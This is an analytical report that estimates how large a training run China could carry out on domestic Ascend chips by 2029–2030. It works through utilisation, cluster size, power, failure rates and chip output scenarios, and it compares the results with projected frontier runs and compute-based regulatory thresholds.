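The available chips are those still working from earlier years plus the new ones already installed. A cluster is a group of accelerators that work on the same training run. Utilisation, or model FLOPs utilisation (MFU), is the share of peak arithmetic throughput that goes into useful work on the model.

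A cluster of one million H100e at 35 per cent utilisation for 100 days gives:

10⁶ × 9.89 × 10¹⁴ × 0.35 × 8.64 × 10⁶ = about 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP

The second number is the H100's peak for 16-bit arithmetic, a common format for training. A run entirely in 8-bit arithmetic, at twice the speed, could reach 6 × 10²⁷, but real runs keep some steps at higher precision, so they gain less.

### Training on Ascend chips so far

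The Pangu team trained a model with 718 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns) on about 6,000 Ascend chips. Utilisation reached 30.0 per cent, up from 18.9 per cent in an earlier set-up with about 4,000 chips. Each chip processed about 240 tokens (fragments of words) per second, up from about 150, largely because the chips spent less time waiting for data from one another. At that speed, the cluster could process about 12.6 trillion tokens in 100 days.

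That result comes from a model designed around the hardware. In the team's simulations, a version with 61 layers trained nearly 15 per cent faster than an otherwise identical one with 66. A developer who trains an existing design on Ascend may get less than 30 per cent.

DeepSeek, one of China's leading AI developers, tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips. Epoch AI reports that it could not complete a run even with help from Huawei's engineers. DeepSeek went back to Nvidia. Huawei's success with Pangu therefore showed that its chips could train a large model, but not that its software was ready for other companies.

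The evidence improved in 2026. In June, a team from Huawei and several Shenzhen institutions finished post-training DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which has 1.6 trillion parameters, at above 30 per cent utilisation (金融界, *深圳国产芯片成功训练万亿级 AI 大模型*, 2026). The Shenzhen government said the cluster had 1,000 chips (James, *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*, 2026). Post-training adjusts a model that has already learned from a huge body of text, so the run is little evidence of whether Ascend chips can handle that first and usually longer stage. *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China's AI self-reliance* (Feng, 2026) still described Chinese chipmakers as struggling with training. Two weeks later, *Can Chinese silicon replace Nvidia?* (Shen, 2026) listed five models trained on local chips and reported that more laboratories were trying those chips for the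 earlier stages of training.

The clearest success by a company other than Huawei came in November. China Telecom trained its Xing4.1-Preview model entirely on 8,192 Ascend 910Cs, according to 量子位's *8192张昇腾训出285B大模型！权重开源，32页训练手册全公开* (2026). The model came third in the agent and coding rankings of SuperCLUE, a Chinese benchmark. It has 285 billion parameters but uses 17 billion for each token. Training takes about six operations per active parameter per token, so an assumed 20 trillion tokens would require about 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. At 30 per cent utilisation, the cluster could do that in 13 days.

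These clusters are still small. *Ascend to Science* (2026) lists a 16-bit peak of 378.9 TFLOPS for each of the 910C's two dies, so one chip equals about 0.77 H100e. China Telecom's cluster therefore had about 6,300 H100e, and the cluster in the worked example is 160 times larger.

A comparison with Nvidia's H100 also suggests utilisation of about 30 per cent. McGuire cites a finding by DeepSeek's researchers that the 910C performs 60 per cent as well as an H100, although its peak speed is 77 per cent of the H100's. At that ratio, a 910C would reach about 31 per cent utilisation where an H100 reached 40 per cent. The finding may not hold for every training job, and a much larger cluster could do worse, so 20 per cent is a sensible low case.

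### What an older process costs at cluster scale

A cluster of one million H100e would need almost two million Ascend 950s. About 256,000 Nvidia chips would provide the same peak arithmetic, at the average performance Epoch AI estimates for Nvidia's 2026 production. If the Ascend 980 is eight times as fast as the 950, Huawei would need about 250,000 chips, but each would contain far more silicon.

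More chips need a larger network. Huawei's coming SuperPoD joins 8,192 Ascend 950s, so two million chips would fill about 240 SuperPoDs. Inside each one, 64 chips share a rack, 16 racks form a group of 1,024 chips, and another layer of switches joins eight groups. Data travelling between distant chips passes through several shared links, any of which may be congested. In Nvidia's 72-chip racks, every chip can send data to the others at full speed, but traffic leaving the rack slows ninefold. Huawei's larger system can work well if software keeps most of the traffic between neighbouring chips. Epoch AI points out that Huawei has not published the figures needed to judge how well the system performs.

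The extra power use is easier to estimate. In 2025 SemiAnalysis estimated that Huawei's CloudMatrix 384, a system of 384 Ascend 910Cs, draws about 560 kW to deliver 300,000 TFLOPS of 16-bit arithmetic, while a 72-chip Nvidia Blackwell rack draws 145 kW to deliver 180,000 TFLOPS. Huawei's system therefore uses about 2.3 times as much energy per operation, partly because of its chips and partly because it has many optical links. At these rates, one million H100e would draw about 1.8 GW in Huawei systems and 0.8 GW in Nvidia systems, excluding cooling.

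Newer Ascends should use less power per operation, but Nvidia also advertises 5.4 times more performance per megawatt for Rubin than for Blackwell. Power will probably raise the cost of Chinese training runs more than it limits their size. McGuire lists electricity generation among the areas where China equals or surpasses the United States.

Failures also increase with the number of chips. Meta's Llama 3 training run on 16,384 H100s in 2024 had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or one for roughly every 50,000 chip-hours. At the same rate, a cluster of two million Huawei Ascend chips would be interrupted every 90 seconds, compared with every 12 minutes for one of 256,000 Nvidia chips. Neither cluster could restart the whole run after each interruption, so the software would have to isolate the failed part and continue on spare chips.

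### From yearly output to the largest run

By the end of 2028, China will probably have made about 4.3 million H100e of accelerators, including those with foreign dies or memory. Epoch AI counts roughly 610,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910Cs and 300,000 older 910Bs from late 2024 and 2025, together equal to about 0.56 million H100e, and estimates another 0.88 million H100e for 2026. Adding about a million a year for 2027 and 2028, in line with published estimates, brings Huawei's total to 3.4 million. Dividing that by Huawei's share of Chinese production, about 80 per cent, gives the national total.

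If 5 per cent of these chips fail or are retired each year, about 3.8 million H100e will remain in autumn 2029 and 3.6 million in autumn 2030.

Operators also have to mount new chips in servers, connect them and test the system before a training run can start. A 100-day run that ends on 31 December starts in late September, so chips that leave the factory after June will probably miss it, leaving only half of the year's output for the run.

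The least certain step is estimating the share of chips that one developer can put in one cluster. In McGuire's example, four Chinese companies divide a supply of Nvidia chips equally and each puts its whole share in one data centre. Each data centre would hold 25 per cent of the supply, but the companies would have no chips left for serving users or running smaller experiments. A more realistic assumption is that the largest developer controls a quarter of China's chips and commits 40 per cent of them to one training run, or 10 per cent of the national stock.

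The table assumes that share, 30 per cent utilisation, a 100-day training run and 16-bit arithmetic. Its accelerator output figures are the bottom, centre and top of the ranges projected for 2029 and 2030.

| Output scenario | Output, 2029 / 2030 (millions of H100e) | Chips available, 2029 / 2030 (millions of H100e) | Largest run in 2029 (FLOP) | Largest run in 2030 (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
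| Low | 2 / 3 | 4.8 / 7.0 | 1.2 × 10²⁷ | 1.8 × 10²⁷ |
| Central | 3 / 6 | 5.3 / 9.4 | 1.4 × 10²⁷ | 2.4 × 10²⁷ |
| High | 6 / 12 | 6.8 / 15.2 | 1.7 × 10²⁷ | 3.9 × 10²⁷ |

In the central case for 2030, the cluster would contain 940,000 H100e, about 3.4 times the size of xAI's Colossus in Memphis, the world's largest AI data centre in late 2025.

Accelerator output in 2030 is four times as high in the high scenario as in the low one, but the largest training run is only 2.2 times as large, because runs also use older chips. Those chips make up more than half of the stock in the low scenario, and their number doesn't depend on what SMIC and CXMT achieve in 2029 and 2030.

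Earlier production also narrows the gap between the most extreme scenarios for 2030. Output that year ranges from 1.7 million H100e, with low yields and no ASML servicing, to 17.8 million, with domestic scanners and no memory limit. Including chips made in earlier years, China would have 6.1 million H100e available in the first case and 21.6 million in the second, a ratio of 3.5 instead of about 10. If scarcity in the first case led the government to concentrate 20 per cent of the chips in one cluster, compared with 10 per cent in the second, the largest training runs would differ by a factor of only 1.8.

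Inference, the work of running finished models for users, can instead widen the gap between the two cases. If it took 4 million H100e in both, 2.1 million would remain for everything else in the poor case and 17.6 million in the rich one, more than eight times as many. Users would probably consume more if more chips were available, which would narrow the gap again. Forecasts that scale the largest training run directly with national output ignore these effects.

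The next table changes one input at a time from the central case for 2030.

| Input | Range | Largest run (10²⁷ FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Output in 2029 and 2030 | Low to high scenario | 1.8–3.9 |
| Share of chips in one cluster | 5–25% | 1.2–6.0 |
| Utilisation | 20–40% | 1.6–3.2 |
| Length of the run | 60–180 days | 1.4–4.3 |
| Number format | 16-bit to entirely 8-bit | 2.4–4.8 |

Concentration has the largest effect, and it depends more on companies and officials than on factories. Old and new chips are hard to combine in one run because they differ in speed, memory and number formats, so a developer would rather train on the newest ones and use the older ones for inference. In the low scenario, a cluster of 0.7 million H100e would take almost half of all the chips made in the first half of 2030, so even 10 per cent concentration would require a good deal of coordination.

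### Comparison with frontier runs

Developers rarely disclose how much compute they use, so most figures for the largest current runs are guesses. In a reply to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) on the forum LessWrong, Vladimir Nesov estimated about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.0 and about 1.5 × 10²⁷ for a larger model planned for 2027. The 2027 figure is a quarter of an earlier guess of 6 × 10²⁷, which Nesov revised in the same reply.

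McGuire reports that frontier training compute has grown 4.2-fold a year since 2018. From 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 2026, the largest run would reach about 9 × 10²⁸ in 2030 at that rate, or about 5 × 10²⁷ if it only doubled each year. In 2024, Jaime Sevilla and colleagues judged runs of about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP feasible by 2030 (*Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?*).

| Training run | FLOP | China's central run for 2030 as a multiple |
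|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.0 (Nesov's guess) | 3 × 10²⁶ | 8 |
| Larger model of 2027 (Nesov's guess) | 1.5 × 10²⁷ | 1.6 |
| Frontier in 2030, doubling each year | 5 × 10²⁷ | 0.5 |
| Frontier in 2030, growing 4.2-fold a year | 9 × 10²⁸ | 0.03 |

By 2029, China could therefore use its own chips for a training run larger than the largest guessed run of 2026. How far behind it would be in 2030 depends more on how fast American developers scale up than on which Chinese output scenario comes true. Going from the low to the high scenario roughly doubles the Chinese run, while the two growth rates for the frontier lead to runs that differ in size by a factor of almost 20.

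Chinese developers can also train on foreign chips. According to McGuire, US rules let them rent restricted Nvidia chips through cloud companies but not own them. If the United States had exported 3 million H200s in 2026 and four companies had shared them equally, each could have run 750,000 chips at 35 per cent utilisation for 100 days. That is 2.2 × 10²⁷ FLOP, almost as much as the central estimate for Chinese chips in 2030.

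### Reading capability from FLOP

A smaller run does not always produce a weaker model. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, published *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* on 4 December 2026 (Kaplan, 2026). According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), he wrote that most Claude models released that year used less than 10²⁶ FLOP, including some that set new performance records. Kaplan credits rapid progress in algorithms. Because he wrote "most" and not "all", his statement is compatible with Nesov's guess for Fable.

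Kaplan's figures also show how much capability can improve without better pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's capability index. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 scored 137 on the index, below the 149 of OpenAI's o3, despite a better pretraining result. Much of the difference comes from reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from the results.

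Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, concludes that a rule covering only models above 10²⁶ FLOP can miss capable ones, and Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP since June (IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026)). McCandlish still regards compute as an important basis for AI research.

The statement implies that China may need quite a modest number of chips to train one strong model. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 39,000 H100e running for 100 days at 30 per cent utilisation. That is about 51,000 Ascend 910Cs, or an eighth of the 910Cs Huawei is expected to make in 2026. Chinese developers could therefore assemble the hardware for such a run now, but the resulting model might not be as strong. Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors, and a developer with less efficient methods would need more compute for the same result.

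Finding better methods also takes compute. At an assumed $2 per H100-hour, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP costs about $160 million. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. One such run would be less than 2 per cent of that. The rest pays for customers' use, experiments, reinforcement learning and other models.

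Chinese developers already feel this shortage. In December 2026, MiniMax founder Yan Junjie gave its new M4 model 50 points out of 100 and named limited computing power as the biggest constraint (Chi and Xu (2026), in *China’s AI shifts to software-hardware synergized iteration*). Yan also said that a redesign had made the model 55 times more efficient overall than it was two months earlier. Scarcity can encourage such efficiency gains, but competitors with more chips can copy the ones that MiniMax publishes.

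A developer's total compute over a year is therefore a better guide to its prospects than its largest training run. In the central case for 2030, a Chinese company with a quarter of the country's chips would have about 2.2 × 10²⁸ FLOP a year for training, research and serving users, nine times what the largest run would use.
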